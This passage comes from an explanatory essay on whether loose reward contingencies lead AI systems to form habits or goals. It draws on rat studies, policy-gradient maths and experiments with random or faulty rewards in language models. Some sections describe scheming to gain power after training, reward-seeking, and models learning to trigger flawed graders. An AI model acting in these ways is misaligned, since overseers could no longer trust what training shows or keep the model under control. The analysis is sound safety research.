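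The strength of this reply depends on how varied the training tasks are. A general problem-solver saves nothing on a single narrow task, and some people who accept the reply expect it to apply only to training on a very wide range of tasks. Networks also may not favour the right kind of compactness. A short computer program can repeat the same search step thousands of times, but a standard language model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of output, so a long search does not fit easily. The model can get around this by reasoning in text, which lets it build on its earlier output. Searching afresh in every situation would also be slow, and stored heuristics could avoid much of that work.

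A compact policy need not have one fixed goal. A network could store a rule that generates goals from the situation, so that it tries to checkmate in chess and to score in football. Such a network would behave less habitually than the hopeful argument supposes, but it wouldn't pursue a single goal everywhere.

If training favours compact policies, it does so however closely reward follows action. Loosening the reward would therefore not remove the pressure towards a general goal, and a supporter of the hopeful argument would have to show that loose rewards encourage habits strongly enough to outweigh that pressure.

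### The dispute over wrapper-minds

nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, gave the name "wrapper-mind" to a system whose fixed goal directs all its other abilities from outside. Critics of the idea see no good reason to assume that every advanced AI will have this structure. Its defenders accept that heuristics are often faster and may be all a system needs in familiar surroundings, but they expect sufficiently varied training to push towards a wrapper-mind.

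Suppose a boat-racing game sometimes moved into space, or asked the player to design the fastest boat instead of steering one. Heuristics for steering would then be useless, but a system with the goal of winning could work out how to win the new game. With enough variety, the network couldn't store all the heuristics it needed. It would have to generate new ones during play, and training would favour the ones that helped it achieve whatever was rewarded. If resources were sometimes scarce, pursuing anything else would reduce the system's reward, so training would gradually weaken its other goals.

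One condition of this defence is that the reinforcement schedule must be coherent, meaning that it mostly rewards actions that serve the same goal. If it rewards winning some races and punishes winning others because of arbitrary features of each race, the system has no simple goal to learn. Defenders add that such incoherent training would also fail to develop the general problem-solving that makes AI powerful. If so, developers could use it to keep a system from learning goals only by accepting a less capable system, and few would want to.

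An incoherent schedule is different from a loose one. If winning always earned a reward under a blue sky and never under a grey one, and losing did the opposite, ΔP for winning would be 1 on blue days and −1 on grey days. The contingency would be as tight as possible, even though ΔP would average 0 over equal numbers of both. On a loose schedule, the boat would earn about the same reward whatever it did and whatever the weather. A system that could see the sky could learn to win on blue days and lose on grey ones. The incoherent schedule would be effectively loose only for a system that could not see the sky. The defenders' claims about incoherence are therefore weak evidence about looseness.

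Critics of the defence point out that a system's own behaviour affects which rewards it encounters. A boat might happen to earn points by circling in a lagoon, then circle so often that it rarely finishes a race. The reward for finishing would then have little chance to change its behaviour. A skilled chess program might never receive a new reward for exposing its king, because its earlier training taught it to protect the king. Rate-correlation theory includes a similar point about rats. Premise 2 is therefore harder to assess, because nobody can tell from the reward function alone how loose a system's training is.

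### Selection for whatever earns reward

Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offers a way to compare these predictions. In this model, a cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as Turner's trash-grabbing heuristic. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Mallen's example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for getting a high score from a second network that rates its work. At least three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

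- **Reward-seeking:** the agent tries to get whatever the grader rewards.
- **Scheming:** the agent earns reward so that it will remain influential after training and can gain power for some long-term goal.
- **A kludge:** the agent has several narrower motivations that together produce high reward, such as passing tests in some tasks and pleasing the rater in others.

Habits belong in the last group, since a kludge can include rote behaviour that aims at no result. Mallen doubts AI will end up with a very fragmented kludge. When an AI meets a new kind of task, it may have no suitable heuristic but still know which actions would earn reward. Training then strengthens the general motivation that led it to those actions. On the other hand, developers might use only a few reward functions, and then one motivation for each could be enough. Heuristics are also faster than reasoning about reward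 or long-term plans.

In this model, contingency affects how strongly training selects between patterns. If careful planning earns an average reward of 0.9 and a rote response earns 0.5, training will strongly favour planning. If looser grading changes the averages to 0.71 and 0.70, planning loses nearly all of its advantage. This is the most promising route from loose rewards to fewer goals, but a good habit loses its advantage over a bad one in the same way. The result then depends mainly on what Mallen calls implicit priors, which are influences other than selection for rewarded behaviour. They include the human text that the model first learned to imitate, any tendency towards fast computations, which favours habits, and any tendency towards simple ones, which may favour general goals. A model that could already plan before reinforcement learning might go on planning, because loose rewards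 would select only weakly against it.

Developers can also deliberately weaken the role of outcomes through process-based supervision, which rewards an AI for the steps it takes rather than the results it achieves. Mallen says this reduces the correlation between outcomes and selection, which should make motivations aimed at outcomes less likely. It may be the closest published proposal to the hopeful argument, but it does not require a loose action-reward contingency, since a grader who judges every step can tie reward very tightly to action. By Mallen's account, process-based supervision also does nothing to reduce selection for schemers, who would take the approved steps as a means to later power.

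In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen stresses that all three kinds of motivation can produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour in deployment. An AI that cheats on tests because of a narrow kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, whereas a capable reward-seeker would have reason to find new ways of getting reward. Developers therefore cannot tell from high reward in training whether they have produced habits or goals. Mallen also warns that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen expects these motivations to change during deployment as systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, so even if loose rewards did produce habits, they might not last.

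## What does a loosely contingent reward teach a neural network?

The hopeful argument works only if loose rewards affect neural networks the same way they affect animals. Whether they do depends partly on how training updates the network. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when above-average reward follows it. The average size of this change is proportional to ΔP, which is how much the action changes the chance of reward.

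### The policy-gradient update

Suppose that a network in some situation takes action a with probability π(a), and that the average reward after this action is R(a). The network's average reward is then

J = Σ π(a) R(a),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Training tries to increase J by adjusting the weights. This changes the probabilities but not what each action earns, so the slope of J with respect to the weights, ∇J, is

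∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a).

The algorithm cannot calculate this sum directly, because it never sees the rewards for actions the network did not take. However, ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), which turns the sum into an average over the actions the network does take:

∇J = E[r ∇log π(a)].

Here r is the reward, ∇log π(a) is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more likely, and η again sets the speed of learning. At each step, the algorithm samples an action, observes r and moves the weights by η × r in the direction ∇log π(a).

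Probabilities sum to 1, so an adjustment that makes some actions likelier makes others less likely, and ∇log π(a) averages out to zero. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Therefore

E[r ∇log π(a)] = Cov(r, ∇log π(a)).

On average, the network learns only from the part of the reward that varies with what it does. Adding the same bonus to the reward for every action doesn't change that average, and in practice algorithms subtract the average reward from each reward to reduce noise.

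Now take a network that either presses a lever, with probability p, or does not. A single weight θ holds its preference for pressing, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). In this case ∇log π(a) is 1 − p after a press and −p otherwise. If P₁ and P₀ are the chances of reward with and without a press, the average update (leaving out η) is

p(1 − p)P₁ − (1 − p)pP₀ = p(1 − p)ΔP.

For a network that already presses 90% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.09, which gives these results:

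| Chance of reward with a press | Chance without a press | ΔP | Average update | Attempts until signal equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 277 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | never |

The last column assumes that p stays at 0.9 and that the algorithm subtracts 0.5 from each reward. Over n attempts, the systematic part of the change grows in proportion to n and the random part in proportion to √n, so the systematic part eventually becomes larger unless it is zero. In the bottom row, half of the actions earn a reward on average, but the network has nothing to learn from those rewards.

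Loosening the contingency therefore makes learning slower and noisier, but nothing in the calculation favours habits over goal-directed actions. In Perez and Dickinson's model of rats, a loose schedule removes goal-directed strength but leaves habit strength intact, because the two follow different learning rules. The policy-gradient method applies one rule to all the weights, so a loose contingency weakens the whole update. The covariance in that update resembles the correlation that produces goal-directed strength in the rat model. This does not make the trained network goal-directed, because the covariance determines only how the weights change, and the resulting computation could be either habitual or goal-directed.

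The rule predicts that a loosely rewarded network will respond less if each press carries a penalty. With a penalty c, ΔP − c replaces ΔP in the formula, and the network learns to stop pressing once c exceeds ΔP. For a learner that chooses how fast to press, the slope of the feedback function takes the place of ΔP. On an interval schedule, this slope is almost zero when the learner presses fast, so even a tiny penalty would make a network settle at a slower pace, as rats do. As with people, slowing down would not be evidence of habit.

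### Chance drift and clipping

When ΔP is zero, the average update is zero, but individual updates still change the weights. The preference for pressing rises a little after a press that happens to be rewarded and falls after one that isn't. It therefore wanders at random, and p changes more slowly the closer it gets to 0 or 1. In the example above, a typical update changes p by 0.063η at p = 0.5, by 0.014η at 0.9 and by 0.0005η at 0.99. If the steps are small, a network that starts at 0.9 will reach 0.99 before 0.01 about three times in four. It will then press nearly every time for a long while, even though pressing has never affected its chance of reward.

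How strongly drift entrenches a policy depends on the algorithm. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) analyses a version in which rare actions produce larger updates. It measures the effect using entropy, which is lower when a policy concentrates its probability on fewer actions. With two actions and random rewards, entropy falls on average when each action's probability is between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises outside that range. In this version, drift therefore makes a policy with no strong preference favour one action more, but weakens a preference that is already very strong.

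Clipping may add a systematic bias. Algorithms often make several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the network from changing too much, clipping cancels any further push on a token (a word or part of a word) once its probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious Rewards* that this limit favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, while a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Even random rewards could therefore strengthen, on average, whatever the network already tends to write.

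### Training on coin flips

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model from Alibaba that specialises in mathematics, for 300 steps on maths problems. They used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem (here 16) and compares the reward of each answer with the group's average. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems. The main runs differed in the rule for giving reward:

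| A response earned reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Only the coin flip is loose in the relevant sense, because nothing the model wrote could change its chance of reward. The rules that rewarded wrong answers and filled boxes tied reward tightly to something other than being right.

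How often the reward came made little difference to the final gain in accuracy. When Shao and colleagues varied the chance of a random reward from 0.1% to 70%, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at each of these settings, though at different speeds. When the chance was zero, the model did not change because every update was zero.

Most of the change seems to have come from a behaviour the model already had. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 included Python code, although it couldn't run the code and only predicted the output. It got 60.9% of these problems right, against 28% of those it tackled in words alone. Training on coin flips raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Even without this training, telling the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. When the model was trained on correct answers instead, its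 use of code rose at first and then fell as it got better at solving problems in words, so an informative reward could move it away from the method it already used most.

The same training usually failed to help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo. One version of OLMo already used code in 98% of its responses, and it was right 21% of the time when it used code and 40% when it didn't, so strengthening its usual behaviour was unlikely to help. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after all the models were released.

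Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with ordinary prompting. In Shao and colleagues' own tests, putting a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin around each question raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as high as 300 steps of training with coin-flip rewards did. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

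### Why random rewards sometimes raise test scores

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. Their random-reward runs gained about 21 points and used more code with clipping, but without it accuracy did not improve reliably and results varied widely with the random seed. Chen and colleagues copied the main settings, but their unclipped runs often improved and their clipped runs sometimes got worse. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

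That ratio is less decisive than it looks, because random updates tend to cancel out over time and a small consistent push does not. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation. Both groups found, however, that random rewards with clipping concentrate the policy on responses it already favoured, which is the point that matters most for habits. Chen and colleagues add that this concentration need not raise accuracy, since a model can also become more confident in wrong answers.

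The paper's explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' total relative reward by an average of n(G − n)/G compared with accurate grading. The reduction is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is also the entire advantage that accurate grading would have given the correct answers, so random rewards leave them with an average advantage of zero in both cases. This can explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less during training, but not why it would rise.

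Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that when given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the effect of such memories inside the network. They followed the model through training that rewarded wrong answers and measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. On MATH-500, the answers became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text, including the question, became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one and traced the recall of stored answers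 to a few middle layers. They could strengthen or suppress this recall by turning certain neurons up or down. This is good evidence that training can activate memorised answers. However, the perplexity results come from a reward tightly contingent on wrong answers, so they are weaker evidence about loose rewards than about misdirected ones.

Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because some models improve on newly generated problems. Chen and colleagues also report that a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps of training without clipping, before training broke down at around step 150. They take such gains as evidence against memorisation, but they also say the two models this Llama model derives from show signs of having seen MATH-500, so this example is fairly weak evidence.

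The effect of random rewards also depends on the training problems. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, gave models random rewards on either 100 maths prompts or 10,000 varied ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on the 100 prompts, but after training on the 10,000 it barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another.

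OLMo 3, which has no comparable bias towards good maths solutions, deteriorated in both cases. Training on the narrow set, which covered maths, made the model slightly more certain. Its score on a test of school-level arithmetic problems fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. On the broad set, entropy rose sharply at around step 400 and all three scores collapsed as the model lost much of what it had learned.

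Clay and colleagues explain the narrow case by saying that common answers earn random rewards more often because the model gives them more often. This can't be the full explanation, because common answers also go unrewarded more often, and the two effects cancel on average. Repetition, which Clay and colleagues also mention, may be a better explanation. With only 100 prompts, the model meets each one many times, so random updates can accumulate on the same responses. The experiment cannot separate the effects of repetition and variety, since the broad set had both more kinds of prompts and a hundred times as many prompts.

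The broad set is the better guide to how developers train general-purpose models. On that set, the loosest possible reward mostly damaged the model and produced neither goals nor stable habits.

### Identical rewards, different learners

In most of these experiments, each model generates its own answers during training, so two models receive different experience even under the same reward rule. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed this difference. They took two versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. The earlier one came from the end of general training on web text, and the later one had seen a further 5 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality material. Mao and colleagues stored answers from each version, attached random rewards, and trained both versions on exactly the same answers and rewards. They ran each combination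 16 times, for 500 updates each, and tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems:

| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

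The later version gained more from the same data, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the whole effect. Something about the network determined how it responded to rewards that carried no information about correctness. A policy-gradient update can make a way of solving problems more reliable only if the network already has it.

The best results also depend heavily on chance. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points. Since the average gain was 4.5 points, the other 15 runs must have averaged only about 0.4. This is roughly what chance drift would produce, with most runs changing the results little and an occasional one improving them. Identifying the successful run also requires checking the answers, which brings back the information that the random rewards left out. The gains also varied across versions of the model. When 12 later versions generated their own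 answers during training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points in only three.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions used in training with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned to solve the training questions, because there were none. It seems to have become more reliable at giving a kind of response that the instruction prompts, which sounds much like strengthening a habit.

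### Graders that make mistakes

Coin flips are an extreme case. Developers usually want to reward good answers, and the contingency loosens because the grader makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe two kinds. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. If ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the rates of these errors, and the errors are otherwise random, the useful part of the training signal shrinks by the factor

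J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

This J (not the average reward above) is the chance of reward for a correct answer minus the chance for an incorrect one, so it equals ΔP when the action is giving a correct answer. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a ΔP of about 0.90. A language model used as a grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a ΔP of about 0.50, still far above the 0 that random reward would give.

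Models can learn from contingencies much looser than these. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which reduces the average ΔP to 0.2. This delayed learning, but a general-purpose Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under accurate rewards. Reversing half of the rewards left nothing to learn, as the formula predicts.

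The formula does not capture everything, however. A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, even though its ΔP was 0.4. In a study of code generation, accurate rewards led to a final score of 20.8. With a ΔP of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The distribution of errors also matters. In one study, reversing the rewards for whole groups of answers, in up to 15% of cases, lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3 to 4.7. When all the rewards for a question are reversed, they are still tightly contingent on whether the answer is correct, but wrong answers earn them.

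The most harmful reward errors are false positives that the model can learn to trigger. In a controlled test, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. Another model, graded by a language model, learned to answer almost every question with the words "Thought Process:" because the grader tended to approve that opening. Both rewards depended closely on a particular phrase, so a developer who looked only at how well they tracked correctness would think the training was loose and miss the strong contingency the model was learning from. When researchers made one such trigger work only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, so the looser contingency prevented the behaviour instead of making it a habit.

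On less clear-cut tasks, it is hard to predict how loose the training will be. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions with different language models as graders, and compared each grader's judgments with those of three leading models. Graders that agreed more closely with the leading models did not reliably produce better training. On one set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with GPT oss scored 0.37 and the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Very weak graders could still do harm, and one left the smallest Qwen model well below its untrained score.

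One likely reason is that the algorithm compares answers to the same question, so a grader that is too generous to every answer can still rank them correctly. A grader that is accurate overall can fail to distinguish between the answers a particular model gives. To know the contingency, developers have to measure it on the model's own answers and keep measuring it as those answers change.

### Whether the amplified behaviour is a habit

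Qwen's use of code is probably the best candidate for a habit in these experiments. The model already tended to use code before reinforcement learning, and rewards assigned by coin flip made the behaviour nearly universal, even though those rewards didn't depend on its results. The behaviour also seems to depend on familiar cues. Shao and colleagues found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, but stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories. Retrieving a memorised answer fits the classic idea of a habit even better, since it can be little more than a link from a prompt to a response.

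But a habit also has to persist after its outcome is devalued. Qwen may use code because that is how it knows to get correct answers, and it might stop if the user no longer wanted correct answers. Retelling a problem does not test this, because it changes the cue but not the value of the answer. The studies of random and noisy rewards measure accuracy, which can be the same whether a model uses code out of habit or in order to be right.

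Random rewards can also entrench any tendency a model already has, including goal-directed ones. If a coding agent predicts the consequences of its commands before running them 90% of the time, chance drift or clipping could raise this to 99%, making the agent more consistently goal-directed than it was before training. This is a serious problem for the hopeful argument. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people plan and pursue results, and if loose rewards mainly amplify existing tendencies, they could amplify the tendencies learned from that text.

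A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different values of ΔP until they performed a task equally well, then make the result unwanted and see which copies kept doing the task. None of these studies did this. They also cover a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none examined how faulty grading affects the training of agents that take many steps in an environment.

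The interval schedule that gave rats habits rewards some effort well but adds almost nothing for more. Coin flips and unreliable graders don't reproduce this either, because a coin flip makes all effort pointless and random grading errors reduce the benefit of being right by the same factor every time. A closer equivalent would be a coding task in which passing half of the tests earned nearly full marks, so a model would gain little from further effort. Such a task could test whether diminishing returns weaken a network's sensitivity to results, as they sometimes do in rats, or merely teach it to stop once it passes half of the tests.

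## Does a network need separate habit and goal systems?

In rats, damage to one part of the brain can prevent habits, while damage to another can impair goal-directed control. If an animal has two controllers, a reward schedule can produce habits by weakening the goal-directed one, as in Perez and Dickinson's model. A standard neural network has one set of weights and no built-in second controller, so a schedule has no separate goal-directed controller to weaken.

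How much this weakens the hopeful argument depends on whether the effect of reward schedules requires separate habit and goal controllers, and on what a network with only one controller can learn.

### Evidence from brain lesions

*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) reviews the evidence for separate habit and goal systems. Lesions of the prelimbic prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum or the mediodorsal thalamus make rats less sensitive both to an outcome's value and to whether their actions cause it. Damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum can have the opposite effect, keeping even extensively trained actions goal-directed.

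Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that these results show a simple competition between habit and goal systems. A rat that ignores devaluation after a lesion may have fallen back on habit, but it may also be confused, or unable to combine what it knows about an action with what it wants. Habitual responses are also fast, and may finish before goal-directed control starts. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum might therefore restore goal-directed behaviour just by giving the slower process more time.

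Some researchers argue that the habit and goal systems cooperate. In one experiment, rats learned to alternate between two responses, each of which earned a different food. The experimenters then withheld food until the rats stopped responding, and gave them one of the foods for free. This prompted the response that had usually followed that food, not the one that had earned it, even when the food had lost its value. In related experiments, rats responded less vigorously when the food earned by the response had lost its value. A habit-like link seems to select the response, and the value of the food it earns then affects how vigorously the rat performs it. If so, a reward schedule does not simply switch control from one system to the other, even in rats.

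### Habits from repetition alone

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, proposed that habits come from repeating an action, with no direct contribution from reward. For each situation, their model stores a habit strength H for every available action. After each choice, the strengths change as follows:

H(chosen) ← H(chosen) + η(1 − H(chosen))

H(other) ← H(other) + η(0 − H(other))

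The same rule appears in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*. If η is 0.1 and H, the habit strength of pressing, starts at zero, ten presses in a row raise it to 0.65, whether or not they earn any food. Reward affects habit strength only indirectly, through a separate goal-directed controller that learns what each action earns and leads the animal to repeat rewarded actions. This avoids the problem Nebe and colleagues raised with model-free learning, that it depends too much on reward to be a good model of habit.

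A third component, the arbiter, divides control between the habit and goal-directed controllers. In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024), the arbiter gives more control to whichever one distinguishes more sharply between the available actions. The goal-directed controller distinguishes sharply when some actions earn much more reward than others, and the habit controller does when some actions have much stronger habits than others.

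Bogacz (2020) notes in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* that the model explains the effect of schedules by the different shapes of their feedback functions. In the earlier example, one press in 20 is rewarded on the ratio schedule, and the average interval on the interval schedule is one minute. If a rat can press 20, 40, 60 or 80 times a minute, it would earn 1, 2, 3 or 4 pellets a minute on the ratio schedule (standard deviation 1.12), but between 0.95 and 0.99 on the interval schedule (standard deviation 0.014). On the interval schedule, the goal-directed controller therefore has almost no basis for choosing one rate over another, so habit takes over.

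This explanation depends on which alternatives the animal considers. If it can also stop pressing altogether, the standard deviation is 0.39 on the interval schedule and 1.41 on the ratio schedule, so goal-directed control favors pressing on both.

In Bogacz's variant, the goal-directed system assumes that reward rises in proportion to effort. This assumption makes its predictions less accurate on interval schedules, and its greater uncertainty gives habit more influence. In both accounts, the schedule affects behavior through a comparison between two controllers, which a standard network does not make.

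The habit rule itself has a counterpart in AI. Language models first learn to predict human text, and each update makes the word that came next more likely and the alternatives less likely, regardless of what the writer achieved by using it. Policy-gradient training later makes similar updates, but scales them by reward. Much of the learning that most resembles habit formation in Miller and colleagues' model therefore happens before the language model receives any reward, and loosening the reward afterwards cannot change it. However, learning by repetition can produce more than simple habits. To predict what someone planning a trip will write next, a language model may have to work out part of the plan.

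Zhang and colleagues question whether the brain has an arbiter, since the evidence for one is still thin. In their model, support for each response builds up according to the animal's current goals until one response reaches a threshold. A strong habit starts close to the threshold, so it may win before the goals have had much influence. This model still learns habits and goals separately, but both feed into a single decision.

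### Habits as compressed behaviour

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, suggest that habits arise because simple descriptions of behaviour are useful. Their agent has two recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The control network, with policy π, chooses the actions. The default network, with policy π₀, learns to imitate the control network while remaining simple. Together they maximise

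E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)],

where E[R] is the expected reward and λ sets the importance of the other terms. L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write it down. L(π | π₀) is the extra length needed to describe how the control policy differs from it. To keep the default policy short, training adds noise to the default network's weights and favours weights that can tolerate a lot of noise, since these store less information.

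The two networks are the same size and receive the same inputs, but they learn different things. In one navigation task, the agent had to reach one goal in 90% of episodes and another in the remaining 10%. When Moskovitz and colleagues disabled the control network, the agent ignored the cue showing the current goal and always headed for the common one. A policy that ignores the cue is shorter to describe and still chooses the correct goal in 90% of episodes.

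In the lever-press simulation, the agent could press a lever, which half the time gave a reward of 1, or choose leisure, which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped producing rewards, and the agent had another 750 trials to adjust. The longer the initial training, the more the agent was still pressing at the end. Disabling the default network reduced this effect.

The penalty for departing from the default policy explains why. For a single choice and a fixed default policy, the best control policy is

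π(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(R(a)/k),

where R(a) is the average reward for action a and k is the weight of the penalty, which was 0.1 in this simulation. Suppose that long training has produced a default policy that presses 95% of the time. Once pressing pays nothing, the formula reduces the odds of pressing by a factor of only 2.7, so the agent still presses 87% of the time. With a default of 50%, it would press 27% of the time. As the default network gradually copies the new behaviour, the odds fall further, but a stronger default takes longer to wear away.

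This simulation is not a devaluation test, because the agent can learn from the missing rewards. It also varies the amount of training, not the contingency. But the formula suggests how contingency could matter. If an action raises the chance of a reward of 1 by ΔP, training multiplies the action's default odds by e^(ΔP/k). When k is 0.1, the factor is 148 for a ΔP of 0.5, but only 1.65 for a ΔP of 0.05. A loosely rewarded agent therefore stays close to its default policy.

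When developers train language models with reinforcement learning, they often use a similar penalty to keep the model close to the version they started from. But nothing has forced that version to be simple, so the penalty would support the hopeful argument only if the starting model consisted mostly of habits.

Even with two networks, most of the settings that Moskovitz and colleagues tried produced a mixture of habit and planning on a task designed to distinguish model-based from model-free choices. Some settings produced a control network that planned and a default network that did not.

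### One objective for habits and goals

In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024), habitual and goal-directed behaviour share more components. A simulated robot acts on an "intention", z, made up of four numbers, and a single policy network turns these into movements. The habitual intention depends only on what the robot sees and has recently seen, while the goal-directed intention also depends on an image of what the robot is trying to reach. In Bayesian terms, the habitual intention is a prior, or initial guess, and the goal-directed intention is a posterior, or that guess revised for the goal.

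Training combines ordinary model-free reinforcement learning with the minimisation of a quantity called free energy:

F = prediction error + D[q(z) ‖ p(z)].

Here p is the distribution of habitual intentions and q is the distribution of goal-directed ones. The first term is small when goal-directed intentions predict what the robot sees now and will see next. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q differs from p. When the robot acts, it searches for a q whose predicted future matches the goal image. The second term keeps q close to p during this search.

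The divergence term also improves the habits. If a\* is the best action, Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, show that

−ln E_p[P(a\* | z)] ≤ −E_q[ln P(a\* | z)] + D[q(z) ‖ p(z)].

The loss for habitual intentions is large when they rarely produce the best action. It can be no larger than the loss for goal-directed intentions plus the divergence between the two kinds of intention. Training reduces this sum, which lowers the limit on the habitual loss, so the habits improve even though the robot learns its actions using goal-directed intentions.

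The robot then averages the two intentions, giving more weight to the more certain one:

z = (z_p/σ_p² + z_q/σ_q²) / (1/σ_p² + 1/σ_q²),

where σ_p and σ_q are their standard deviations. Suppose that habit points left, at −1, and the goal points right, at +1. If σ_p is 1 and σ_q is 0.5, the average is 0.6, so the robot goes right. If practice reduces σ_p to 0.25, the average is −0.6 and it goes left. No separate arbiter is needed, because each intention carries its own measure of uncertainty.

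Han and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze. Each robot first learned to leave by the left exit, which had the larger reward. The experimenters then removed that reward and replaced the goal image with a view of the right exit. In the first two trials after the change, robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training clearly shifted to the right exit, while those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps shifted less. Some robots set off towards the left exit and then turned back.

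Extensive training also slowed later adaptation, but not mainly because habits persisted. The habitual intentions became less certain after the change, so the robots relied more on goal-directed ones, which also had to adjust. Behaviour can therefore be slow to change partly because a goal-directed system is still adjusting.

This test resembles devaluation more closely than the lever-press simulation does, although the experimenters supplied the new goal. It too varied practice rather than contingency. The model has more structure than a standard network, with two distributions, a formula for combining them and a search for suitable intentions. It shows that one objective can train both kinds of behaviour, but not that the distinction would arise in a network without these parts.

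Habits can also help a system pursue new goals. In the 2023 version, robots that had only learned to leave the maze could reach a place shown in an image, seek out a colour or avoid one in at least 97% of trials, without further training. All these goals required going towards one of the two exits, which the robots already did from habit, so the search only had to select from learned behaviour.

### A schedule effect with one controller

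*Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* (Yamada and Toda, 2023) reproduces the difference between ratio and interval schedules without a separate habit system. The simulated animal has a network of 50 responses, such as sniffing, grooming and pressing a lever. The animal chooses a response for the reward it brings, then follows the shortest path through the network to that response. A link from one response to another is more likely to form if that transition has earned a reward.

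On an interval schedule, food is more likely to be available after a pause, so the animal often earns food when it turns to the lever after doing something else. The lever therefore becomes linked to many other responses, and pressing becomes a step on the way to them. After devaluation, the animal no longer chooses to press for food, but it still presses on the way to doing something else. On a ratio schedule, a press is as likely to earn food after another press as after a different response, so fewer of these links develop.

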